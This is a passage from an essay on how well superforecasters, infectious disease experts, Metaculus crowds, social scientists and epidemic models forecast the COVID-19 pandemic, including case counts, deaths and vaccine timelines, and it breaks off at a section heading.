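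A forecaster has to notice a change before updating can help. The first extreme outcome could be a rare event under the old conditions, and someone who reacts strongly to every surprise will do worse in calm times. The most accurate tournament forecasters usually revised in small steps, which may be too slow after a large shift. Winton Centre's *New blog* describes superforecasters who, on 20 February 2020, gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, and who saw no reason to change that forecast after two weeks.

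### Evidence that would separate the two views

To find out whether skill carries over, researchers need the same people's scores from before and after a sudden change, and a simple baseline for the same questions. They should pick the "best" forecasters using only the earlier scores, since anyone picked after the crisis may just have been lucky. They can then measure how closely the two rankings match. The correlation between seasons on the Good Judgment Project's leaderboards was about 0.4. If skill is general, the correlation across a shock should be about as high, but if skill depends on conditions, it should be much lower, and could be negative if many forecasters resemble A and B.

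Researchers also need to separate the first days of a crisis from the weeks that follow. If the skill that carries over into a crisis is fast updating, good forecasters should miss the initial shock about as badly as everyone else and then recover sooner. Averaging over the whole crisis would hide this pattern. For such comparisons, Rossi describes the fluctuation test, which averages the difference between two forecasters' squared errors over a moving window and looks for the window with the largest gap. Searching many windows makes it easier to find a large gap by chance, so the test uses a stricter threshold than a single comparison would.

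Adding more forecasters would not make up for having only one crisis. A study of 400 people could measure the correlation between forecasters' rankings in calm times and in a crisis to within about 0.1, which is easily enough to tell 0.4 from zero. But habitual pessimists would rank high in a crisis that turned out worse than expected and low in one that turned out milder, so the same study might find a different correlation in another crisis. The best evidence would come from several separate shocks, or from one that affected places differently and at different times. The pandemic partly meets this condition because its waves rose and fell on different dates in different countries.

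## Did proven forecasters see the pandemic coming in early 2020?

By early February 2020, superforecasters were estimating how far a new virus from Wuhan would spread. On the best-documented question, they later gave the actual outcome a 3% chance. Infectious disease modellers and the Metaculus crowd also made large errors in March, though the size of the modellers' best-known error is disputed.

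### January and early February

Some alarming information was already public in January 2020. Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020), a blog post with a timeline of what experts and commentators said about the virus, records that on 25 January Imperial College London estimated the virus's reproduction number at 2.6. At that rate, each infected person would infect 2.6 others on average, so if nothing slowed the virus, ten rounds of infection would turn one case into about 14,000. By the end of the month, the WHO had declared an international emergency and there were about 10,000 confirmed cases.

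On 4 February Neil Ferguson of Imperial College said his team thought China was detecting only one in ten of its cases, and other countries one in four. He expected the rest of the world to see peaks of infection later in the year, according to *A failure of prediction*, a blog post written after the virus had spread.

SARS, a related virus, was a more reassuring precedent. It killed 774 people in 2002–03 and then disappeared. The new virus had killed more people than SARS by 9 February, according to a question on Good Judgment Open (2020), Good Judgment's public forecasting website.

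### The 200,000-case question

On 28 January, when the WHO's latest count was 2,798 cases, the same website, Good Judgment Open, asked how many the WHO would have reported by 20 March (*How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020). The five possible answers ranged from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000". The highest was correct, as the count passed 200,000 on 19 March after about six doublings in just over seven weeks.

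Two accounts of what the superforecasters expected seem to conflict. Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex) reports that on 20 February they put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3%. But TIME's *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) credits "Good Judgment's team" with predicting in early February that there would be between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and adds that the world reached 200,000 one day early. Good Judgment also counts its early COVID-19 forecasts among its successes, according to Built In's *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*.

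The two accounts are compatible because Law reports the answer that the superforecasters thought most likely, while Alexander reports the probability they gave to the answer that came true. On 13 March, *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published the superforecasters' probabilities for the same question. They put 86% on the range from 100,000 to 200,000, down from a peak of 96% in early March. At that peak, they gave at most 4% to all the other answers combined, including the correct one.

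| Date (2020) | Reported cases worldwide | Superforecasters' view of the 20 March count |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | More than 10,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 most likely |
| 20 February | Under 82,000 | 3% on more than 200,000 |
| Early March | About 90,000 | Up to 96% on 100,000 to 200,000 |
| 13 March | 125,288 (12 March) | 86% on 100,000 to 200,000, 13% on more than 200,000 |
| 19 March | More than 200,000 | Question closes |

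These forecasts came from Good Judgment's panel of professional superforecasters. Good Judgment Open has a much larger public crowd, and 831 people there made 3,268 forecasts on this question. The crowd finished with 100% on the correct answer, but the count had already passed 200,000 by then, so the closing figure doesn't show what the crowd believed in February.

Missing by only one day is weak evidence that the forecast was nearly right, because the count was rising so fast. On 27 March, a week after the deadline, WHO (2020) reported 509,164 cases, more than two and a half times the top of the range the superforecasters considered most likely.

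The 3% forecast has a Brier score of (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible score and always saying 50% would score 0.25. But a single bad miss barely affects a long record. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters averaged about 0.125 on this scale for forecasts in a question's first week. If a forecaster had that average over 99 questions and then scored 0.94 on the next one, the average would rise only to 0.133. One miss also can't prove poor calibration, since 3% events sometimes happen.

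### Could they have known?

On 25 February, *As COVID-19 Goes Global, New Risks Increase Across the World* (Steinbock, 2020) put the number of cases at just under 80,000 in China and almost 1,800 elsewhere. That was less than one and a half doublings from 200,000, with more than three weeks left. The total on 20 February was slightly lower, but still fewer than two doublings away.

That makes the outcome look easier to foresee than it was, because China's count had almost stopped growing. Even on 27 March, the WHO's entire Western Pacific region, which includes China, had only 100,018 cases. If China stayed at about 80,000, the other countries had to go from 1,800 cases to about 120,000, which is six doublings, or one every four days. Someone who expected most countries to contain their outbreaks would have thought this very unlikely. Ferguson's estimate that those countries were missing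 three out of four cases was a good reason to doubt that they could contain them.

The superforecasters had less excuse in March. Two weeks after their 3% forecast, they still saw no reason to change it, according to the Winton Centre, even though the virus was by then spreading in several countries. They raised it to 13% only after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and a 13% forecast still gets a poor Brier score of 0.76.

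Eurasia Group's bulletin shows how someone could have reached such a low figure so late. The WHO's total had just risen by about 7,000 in a day, and Eurasia Group calculated that at this rate it would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. But the previous day's rise had been only about 5,000. If the daily rise had kept growing by just 10% a day, the total would have reached about 213,000. Eurasia Group warned that faster growth could easily take the count past 200,000, but the superforecasters still gave this only about a one in eight chance.

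### The survey of infectious disease modellers

The biostatisticians Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich asked 41 infectious disease modellers for forecasts in 13 weekly surveys from mid-February to mid-May, with between 15 and 22 taking part each week (McAndrew and Reich, 2022, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*). The experts usually gave the smallest, most likely and largest values they thought possible. The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

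The first survey opened on 17 February and asked experts whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April, according to McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. Just over 60% thought it would, Reich recalled in an article reposted in This Song Is Sick's *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*. By the time of the article, in March, the country already had 11,274 confirmed cases. Reich called the outbreak a "black-swan event", one that even experts struggle to anticipate.

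The best-known result comes from the fifth survey, on 16–17 March. The news site FiveThirtyEight published the experts' forecasts of US cases on 29 March. The average was about 20,000, but the actual number was 122,653, according to a column in UnHerd. Only three of the 18 experts gave a range that included the actual number. The experts' combined 80% range, which was 10,500 to 81,500 according to the conservative blog Power Line, also missed it. Simply assuming that exponential growth would continue gave a much better forecast, according to *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April*, a newsletter-style summary of pandemic news.

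Three of the 18 experts' 80% ranges contained the outcome, but that alone doesn't show poor calibration. All 18 were forecasting the same number, so a shared error could make nearly all their ranges miss together. One forum user wrote that about 14 ranges should have contained the outcome, but withdrew the claim after another user pointed this out. Still, many of the ranges were narrow, and the actual figure lay far outside them, which suggests overconfidence.

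Some readers also suspected that FiveThirtyEight had printed the wrong date. McAndrew and Reich's weekly question asked for the count on the coming Sunday, which would have been 22 March. The official count on 23 March was about 33,000, so the count on 22 March would have been less than twice the forecast of 20,000, and within the combined range. FiveThirtyEight staff insisted that 29 March was correct, and the dispute was never clearly settled.

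The undisputed results make a large error over two weeks plausible. In the first four surveys, the combined forecast for the coming Sunday was 51% too low on average. If that error compounded over a second week, the experts' two-week forecast would be about a quarter of the actual number.

Forecasting was difficult partly because the experts were predicting reported cases, which depend on testing as well as infections. Hot Air (2020), another conservative blog, points out that the United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day around the time of the survey and 100,000 a day by 29 March. An expert could have been right about the spread of the virus and still badly wrong about the count. A week later, the experts' average forecast for 29 March was 117,000, against about 139,000 on the count Hot Air used. Cases had quadrupled that week, according to the World Economic Forum's *Total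 US cases quadruple in one week* (2020), so the new forecast was a considerable improvement, though still too low.

McAndrew and Reich also compared each expert with an "unskilled" forecaster, who treats every value between the experts' lowest and highest as equally likely. On weekly cases, the typical expert did worse than this baseline in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The experts' combined 90% range contained the outcome in all 13 weeks, which suggests that it was, if anything, too wide. It was wide because the experts disagreed, even though many were individually too confident. Their early forecasts of deaths by the end of the year were better than their forecasts of weekly cases.

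McAndrew and Reich also used the survey to test track records within the crisis, giving more weight to experts who had done well in earlier weeks. This did not significantly improve on equal weights, because the same experts did not stay ahead from one survey to the next. But any skill would have been hard to detect, since only 48 questions could be checked and the way they were asked changed.

Superforecasters soon joined the survey. Tom Liptay, one of the most highly rated, told UnHerd that in the early weeks people should have allowed for anything from very few American deaths to millions. On 25 March he gave an 80% range of 3,000 to 50,000 for US deaths by 13 April, with a best estimate of 12,000. The actual number was 22,108, which was within his range but nearly twice his best estimate. After three questions the superforecasters seemed to be beating the experts, but Liptay called that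 mostly "statistical noise".

### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus hosted more than 18,000 predictions about the pandemic in its first months, according to Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey, in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, who include two of its founders. Tamay (2020), in *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported*, asked on 6 February for the worldwide count on 2 March. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported* (2020) asked on 4 March about the Americas, and similar questions covered other WHO regions. These are the crowd's median forecasts when the questions closed:

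| Question | Date of count | Closing forecast | Actual | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamay: worldwide | 2 March | 94,100 | 89,197 | 77 |
| Metaculus: Americas | 27 March | 98,700 | 81,137 | 59 |
| Metaculus: Eastern Mediterranean | 27 March | 37,000 | 35,249 | 53 |
| Metaculus: Western Pacific outside China and Taiwan | 27 March | 20,700 | 17,940 | 41 |
| Metaculus: Africa | 27 March | 2,361 | 2,419 | 57 |

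These forecasts look good, and four of the five were too high, whereas the experts' forecasts were too low. But the questions stayed open until within a day or so of the count, when most of the answer was already known. The crowd did much worse when it had to forecast further ahead. One Metaculus user recalled that in mid-March the crowd's median for the Americas was too low by a factor of about six, similar to the experts' error for the United States. The user thought this was probably the crowd's worst question and blamed the surge in testing, especially in New York.

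Experts and Metaculus could be compared directly only once the expert surveys began to include Metaculus forecasts of the same quantities. A forum user who compared them initially found that the experts had done somewhat better, but reversed that conclusion when more results came in. There is too little early data to show that either group was better, though crowds did well compared with the surveys later in the spring.

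### Was it a failure to predict or a failure to act?

Alexander argues that the virus was very hard to predict in mid-February, because the best forecasting institutions all missed it. He cites the superforecasters and the stock market, which reached an all-time high on 12 February and didn't start to plummet until mid-March. He thinks the real failure was that journalists and officials treated an unproven danger as no danger. In his view, an expert estimate of a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic would have justified quarantines and social distancing.

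Alexander's examples are people who prepared without claiming to know what would happen. On 6 February the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and she later urged readers to stock up on essentials. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also called for preparation in February. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, citing a forecast of up to a million cases, but about 30,000 occurred. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because her point was that the worst case was possible and worth preparing for.

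Whether this argument justifies a precaution depends on the probability of a pandemic and the precaution's cost. If a precaution costs $5 and would prevent a $100 loss in a pandemic, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so someone who believes 10% should act and someone who believes 3% should not. If it costs only $1, as stockpiling masks might, both should act. Alexander's argument therefore supports cheap precautions even at the superforecasters' probability, but expensive ones, such as closing businesses, needed a higher probability unless the loss they would prevent was very large.

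A forecaster could have given the 3% while still expecting a serious pandemic, if they thought that it would spread more slowly or that countries would test too little to report 200,000 cases by 20 March. But another forecast suggests that the superforecasters were also optimistic over a longer period. In early February they gave a 78% chance that the euro area would not have a quarter of negative growth before the end of 2020, according to the 6 March edition of *Superforecaster Fridays*. By 6 March, they had lowered this only to 51%. The euro area went into a deep recession that spring.

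The stock market's high in February 2020 is only weak evidence that investors missed the risk of a pandemic. If they thought there was a 5% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 30%, prices should have fallen by only about 1.5%, and gains for other reasons could easily have hidden a fall that small. The high is consistent with investors seeing a small but real risk, and we can't use it to tell whether they put that risk at 1% or 5%.

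*A failure of prediction* disputes Alexander's premise. It agrees that forecasters, markets and officials put the chance of a serious pandemic below 5% in early February, but argues that this was much too low given what people knew then. The post lists ten ways the virus could have escaped control, such as spreading before symptoms appeared or reaching a country that lacked the means to detect it. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening and any one was enough, the virus would have had about a 40% chance of escaping control. The author initially estimated an 80% chance that the virus would spread widely.

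The post has some weaknesses as evidence. Its author wrote it knowing the outcome, left out the ways the virus might have fizzled out, and admits wrongly expecting China to fail to control it. Several of the ten routes also depend on each other, so the true figure would be lower than a simple calculation gives. But Ferguson's warning on 4 February, made before the outcome was known, supports the same conclusion.

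One outcome can't show which probability was right, but it does favour the higher ones. If one forecaster had given a 20% chance of more than 200,000 cases and another 3%, the result would favour the first by a factor of 20 ÷ 3, or nearly seven. That is substantial, but a strong earlier record for the second forecaster could outweigh it. Alexander's defence is most convincing for mid-February, when most known cases were in China and the outbreak there was slowing. It is much less convincing for early March, when the superforecasters became more confident in the wrong answer as evidence against it accumulated.

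UnHerd's column agrees with Alexander and adds that officials and journalists have little reason to warn about a 10% risk, since nine times out of ten nothing happens and they look foolish. It also concedes that some of the people who seem to have been right may just be the ones we remember. Alexander suspects that the people he praises gave no higher probabilities than the experts did, but he doesn't report any numbers from them, so nobody can compare their forecasts with the superforecasters' 3%.

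## How accurate were subject experts about the pandemic's first year?

By April 2020 researchers had begun asking experts how the rest of the year would go. They asked epidemiologists about deaths, vaccine scientists about vaccines, and psychologists about how society would change. Few of these experts had a record of scored forecasts, so most of the surveys tested how much knowing a subject helps someone forecast in a crisis.

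### Deaths and infections in Britain

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared the forecasts of 140 British experts with those of 2,086 members of the public. Nearly everyone answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. The researchers found the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Members of the public took a numeracy test, and the researchers reported results for the top-scoring quarter separately.

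Everyone estimated four numbers for the end of 2020. These are the median estimates:

| Quantity | Experts | Most numerate public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

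The experts came closest on all four questions, but their lead was much larger on infections and fatality rates than on deaths. The actual death toll was two and a half times their median estimate and three times that of the most numerate members of the public. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have seen early estimates of the fatality rate, in which case their lead there came from knowing the published research.

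The public thought that the virus would infect far fewer people than it did and kill a much larger share of them. These errors partly cancel out in the death forecasts. The most numerate group forecast 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per 1,000 infections, which implies 24,000 deaths, close to the 25,000 they forecast. Comparing only the death forecasts therefore misses most of the difference between what the experts and the public knew.

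Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing each number. The experts' ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time for UK deaths, 40% for infections, 42% for the worldwide fatality rate and 57% for the UK fatality rate. Ranges from the most numerate members of the public contained the outcome between 10% and 27% of the time.

A shared error could explain why too few of the experts' ranges contained the true value for any one number, but this happened for all four. Their medians were too optimistic about deaths and too pessimistic about the worldwide fatality rate, so general optimism can't explain both errors. The survey may have narrowed the ranges by asking for a best estimate first, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just written down.

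### Deaths in the United States

The American modellers whom McAndrew and Reich surveyed each week badly underestimated case counts in the early weeks. Their forecasts of the year's deaths were better. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, the median of their combined forecast ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the actual number was 336,802. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000.

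The same survey produced the much-criticised two-week forecast of cases. The year's death toll depended mostly on how deadly the virus was and how many people it would eventually reach, which the experts could reason about, whereas the case count two weeks later depended on the growth rate and the number of tests, both of which were changing daily.

The experts' combined range for deaths contained the actual toll in all five surveys, but it was very wide, with an upper end of 1.7 million on 30 March. In all five, the typical expert predicted deaths better than an "unskilled" forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the experts' whole range.

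The baseline is easy to beat, though. Almost any expert whose range extended well past the actual toll would have beaten it. Suppose the experts' answers ran from 10,000 deaths to 1.71 million, and one expert thinks 200,000 is most likely, with a minimum of 50,000 and a maximum of 450,000. Under McAndrew and Reich's method, this expert puts nearly four times as much probability on the actual toll as the unskilled forecaster does. But an expert with a maximum of 300,000 puts no probability on it and gets the worst possible score.

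That scoring rule also helps explain why combining the experts worked well. The combined forecast gives some probability to any outcome that at least one expert thought possible, so it rarely scores very badly. It ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than that of any expert who took part in at least ten surveys. It was seldom the best forecast on any one question, but no individual stayed ahead for long.

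By the last of the five surveys, the researchers were also collecting forecasts of the year's deaths from Metaculus. Recchia and colleagues report that the experts' median was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million, while the Metaculus median was 197,000, with a range of 120,000 to 460,000. The experts' median was closer to the actual toll, but the crowd's range was much narrower and still contained it. The crowd did better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better. Calculated from just these figures, its score is about 69,000, compared with 99,000 for the experts. This is only one outcome, and a toll above 460,000 could have reversed the result.

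The experts did worse at estimating how many infections were going undetected. Their median estimates of the share of infections confirmed by tests ranged from 6% to 16%. Models at the time gave similar figures, but some estimates made a year later suggest that the share may have been as low as 0.1% in the early weeks. The experts probably relied on those same models, so the agreement between them was only weak evidence that the experts were right.

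Experts also forecast cases in three states three to five weeks ahead, both if restrictions were loosened and if they were not. In the scenario that McAndrew and Reich judged closer to what each state did, the forecasts were off by 18% in Georgia, 23% in Texas and 5% in Washington. The Georgia result is doubtful because McAndrew and Reich counted the state as not loosening restrictions, although it had extended its stay-at-home order only for people at high risk. If Georgia counts as having loosened restrictions, the error is 75%.

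### Vaccines arrived sooner than expected

Experts underestimated the death toll, but they were too pessimistic about vaccines. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop, and even the fast-tracked Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*. That was less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genome.

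Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June and early July 2020. Half had worked with vaccines for 25 years or more. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* gives their average answers:

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | By early December 2020 |
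| A vaccine is available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020, for US health workers |
| A vaccine is available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

All three milestones arrived around or before the experts' soonest dates. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that the vaccine worked.

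At about the same time, 2,064 ordinary Americans and Canadians answered the same questions. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) found that the public's median dates were within three months of the experts'. The public was more pessimistic about the first large trial, giving it a 55% chance of failure. Journalists, who were quoting officials' hopes for early 2021, were more accurate than either group.

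Forecasters with proven records were no better in spring 2020. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters when the United States would have distributed enough doses of an FDA-approved vaccine for 25 million people. On 25 May they gave a 9% chance that it would happen by the end of March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). They gave a 37% chance to April 2022 or later, down from 51% a week earlier. The country reached that number of doses in early 2021, so the 9% forecast has a Brier score of 0.83. One superforecaster, a semi-retired market researcher, told Time that the timeline of Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, was unrealistic.

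According to an UnHerd essay by another forecaster, the superforecasters later raised their probability to 70% by September and 98% by December. Large swings can be a reasonable response to news, but they should be rare. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 9%, the probability should later reach 70% in at most about 13% of cases, because 70% of the cases that reach it should come true and only 9% of all cases should (0.09 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.13). The swing therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the May forecast was too low given what people knew then.

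The essay suggests that the superforecasters relied too much on how long vaccines take in normal times and on cautious statements from experts. But governments were spending far more than usual, companies were running trial phases in parallel, and most patients cleared the virus, which suggested that a vaccine could teach the immune system to do the same. Kane and colleagues also warned in their 2020 paper that past vaccine timelines might be a poor guide. Starting from a base rate had served forecasters well in the tournaments but probably misled them here.

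Other groups were also too pessimistic. In mid-July, the prediction market Hypermind put the chance that the FDA would approve a vaccine that year at less than one in three (Kahn 2020, *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?*). The asset manager Pictet, however, had put the chance of a vaccine by the end of the year at 80%. A model that the Center for Global Development built from expert interviews gave a 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021. But most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May for *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments* correctly thought that a vaccine was likely within 18 months.

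McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu compared subject experts with forecasters who had strong track records in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*. Their monthly surveys, from June to September 2020, included ten experts in vaccines and infectious disease and 11 forecasters from the top 1% of Metaculus users. The combined median date for the first approval in the United States or the European Union was May 2021 in the June survey and April 2021 in the July survey. By September, the median for an emergency authorisation in the United States was January 2021. The 80% ranges all contained the actual month, December 2020, but spanned between one and two years. The group expected an emergency-authorised vaccine to be about 50% effective, but the first one was 95% effective.

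The Metaculus forecasters scored slightly better than the experts on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only six of the 26 questions could be scored, partly because many depended on full FDA approval, which no vaccine had yet received. As a group, the forecasters did better on both questions about efficacy, and the experts did better on both questions about the timing of approval.

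The vaccine forecast wasn't typical of the superforecasters' work in 2020, by Good Judgment's own account. The company's *COVID-19* (2022) scored their forecasts on nine other questions, all about reopening, such as when New York schools would resume in-person teaching. On the original Brier scale, where 2 is the worst score, they scored below 0.1 on six questions and below 0.2 on eight. The exception was the question of when fans would return to German football matches. The superforecasters favoured the right answer until Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return, but the clubs then let fans in anyway. These are good scores, but the company chose the questions and compared the forecasts with press commentary, not with other scored forecasts.

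### Social scientists and social change

In 2020, journalists also asked psychologists and other social scientists what the pandemic would do to loneliness, prejudice and politics. The Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments to test how well social scientists could predict such changes, described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams received monthly American data from January 2017 onwards on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The second, held six months into that period, had 120 teams and newer data.

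The main score divides a team's average error by the average error of a "no change" rule on the earlier data. If life satisfaction had moved by an average of 0.1 points a month and a team was off by 0.3, its score would be 3. The teams' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second. This standard is harsh because the rule's error comes from predictions only one month ahead in calm years.

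The researchers also tested three simple rules on the same months as the teams, based on the historical average, recent changes and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three rules on only one measure in the first tournament, explicit bias about gender and careers, and on five in the second. Overall, the scientists did no better than the average forecast of 802 ordinary Americans who saw the same data, though they were more accurate on four measures.

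Scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the topic, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. But only one of the winning teams from the first tournament won anything in the second, which is about what luck alone would have produced if about a dozen earlier winners had entered again. Teams in the second tournament forecast between four and five measures on average, with about 45 competitors on each, so a team had roughly a 10% chance of winning at least one by luck. This doesn't show that the teams were equally good, because winning a single contest against dozens of teams is a very noisy sign of skill.

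Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, studied quick judgements, similar to what a psychologist might tell a journalist. In April and May 2020, 717 psychological scientists and 394 ordinary Americans predicted how much measures such as trust, depression and violent crime would rise or fall. Six months and a year later, the scientists' predictions of direction were on average no better than chance. Neither their training nor expertise in the topic helped. In the autumn, the researchers asked another group of scientists how things had changed over the previous six months, and their answers were also no better than chance.

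Expertise in a topic helped in the tournaments but not in this survey. One plausible reason is that tournament teams had years of data and could build a model, whereas most survey respondents answered from intuition. The studies also defined expertise differently. The tournaments considered a team's publications, while Hutcherson and colleagues relied on self-reports.

### Credentials and track records

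Experts' ranges were often too narrow before the pandemic too. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of about 5,000 ranges professionals gave in their own fields, across 27 studies. The ranges should have contained the answer 90% of the time, but average coverage was lower in every study. The British experts may therefore have been no more overconfident in April 2020 than in a calm year, but we can't tell because nobody had scored them before the pandemic.

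On average, the British experts' 75% ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, or about 45%. If their errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be roughly twice as wide to contain 75% of outcomes.

Practice and incentives also seem to matter. Weather forecasters, who quickly learn whether they were right, are especially well calibrated. A study of more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports found that the analysts were underconfident, and suggested that this may be because they answer for their mistakes more than most forecasters do. The American modellers received feedback on their earlier forecasts from 9 March. Their weekly case forecasts started far too low but were within 3% on average in the last nine surveys. Case growth also slowed in those weeks, which made forecasting easier.

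These surveys selected most of their experts by occupation, publications or years in the field. Such credentials were useful evidence that a person knew the fatality rate or how a vaccine trial works, but much weaker evidence that the person could judge how uncertain the future was. Only scored forecasts can show that ability. The public may not make this distinction. Hutcherson and colleagues found that people expected psychological scientists to predict social change more accurately than politicians, ordinary people and most other kinds of scientists.

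## How did epidemic models perform when the trend turned?

Most of the expert surveys of 2020 produced at most a few dozen checkable forecasts, while epidemic models produced millions. Teams reran the models every week for a year and a half, for every American state, through several waves of infection. The record is long enough to examine separately the weeks when the epidemic changed direction.

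### How the models forecast

Most mechanistic models of the pandemic were compartment models. The simplest kind sorts everyone into three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the virus; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who can do neither. If an infection lasts a week, one line of arithmetic moves the epidemic forward:

new infections = R × infected × (susceptible ÷ population)

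R is the average number of people each infected person infects when everybody is susceptible. In a population of one million with 10,000 infected, 790,000 susceptible and an R of 2, 2 × 10,000 × 0.79 = 15,800 people catch the virus in the next week, and the earlier 10,000 recover. The week after that, about 24,500 people catch it, because there are more infected people and only slightly fewer left to infect. In this example, infections start to fall once less than half the population is susceptible, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other. Forecasting teams added detail to this kind of model, such as age groups, travel between cities and a group for people who have caught the virus but can't yet spread it.

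Statistical models extrapolate from past data without simulating the population. A simple one fits a curve to recent weeks and extends it. More elaborate ones estimate how fast growth is changing, or use a neural network trained on cases, hospital admissions and other data.

Both kinds of model take the rate of spread from the recent past. If people in the example halve their contacts, R falls from 2 to 1, and next week brings 7,900 infections instead of 15,800. A modeller who estimated R from last month's data will still forecast a rise. The error compounds, so a forecast that uses twice the true R is too high by a factor of 2 after one week and 16 after four, ignoring the decline in susceptible people. If a more contagious variant spreads, the forecast will be too low instead. A statistical model may not contain R, but it makes the same error because it extends the old growth rate.

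Few modellers tried to forecast changes in behaviour. Of the 28 models of deaths that Cramer and colleagues scored, only seven assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Forecasts of deaths

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The Hub eventually collected weekly forecasts from more than 100 models, according to Colonna and colleagues. It combined them into an ensemble, at first by averaging them and from late July 2020 by taking their median at each probability level, so that one extreme forecast had little effect. The CDC used the ensemble forecasts in its public communications.

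Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The 28 models included the ensemble and the Hub's baseline, which uses last week's deaths as its middle estimate and sets its ranges from past weekly changes. Because teams skipped different weeks and states, they adjusted each model's scores for the difficulty of the forecasts it made.

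Eighteen of the 28 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. The ensemble had the best weighted interval score, 39% lower than the baseline's, and the two best individual models scored 37% and 36% lower. The worst model's score was more than three times the baseline's. Both mechanistic and mainly statistical models were among the best, and using extra data did not guarantee accuracy.

Most models were overconfident. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, but a typical model's contained about 79%, and the ranges of three models contained only about a third.

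Forecasts further ahead were less accurate but had more skill relative to the baseline. One week ahead, the baseline's average score was 35.8 and the best model's was 24.9, a skill of 0.30. Four weeks ahead, the scores were 70.1 and 39.9, a skill of 0.43. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week and 19 at four, because the baseline predicts no change, which is a reasonable guess for next week but a poor one for next month. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their scores were about three to four times worse than at one week, mostly because the teams underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

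Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble did too, because it took the median forecast and so extended the old trend whenever most models did. Its worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models did better. In some state waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

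The Hub opened too late to capture the first rise in deaths in many states, so its record mostly misses the largest surprise of the pandemic. Cramer and colleagues also warn against judging models only on turning points, because this rewards any model that constantly predicts dramatic change. Judging economists by one correct prediction of an extreme event has the same problem.

### A simple curve against the forecasting teams

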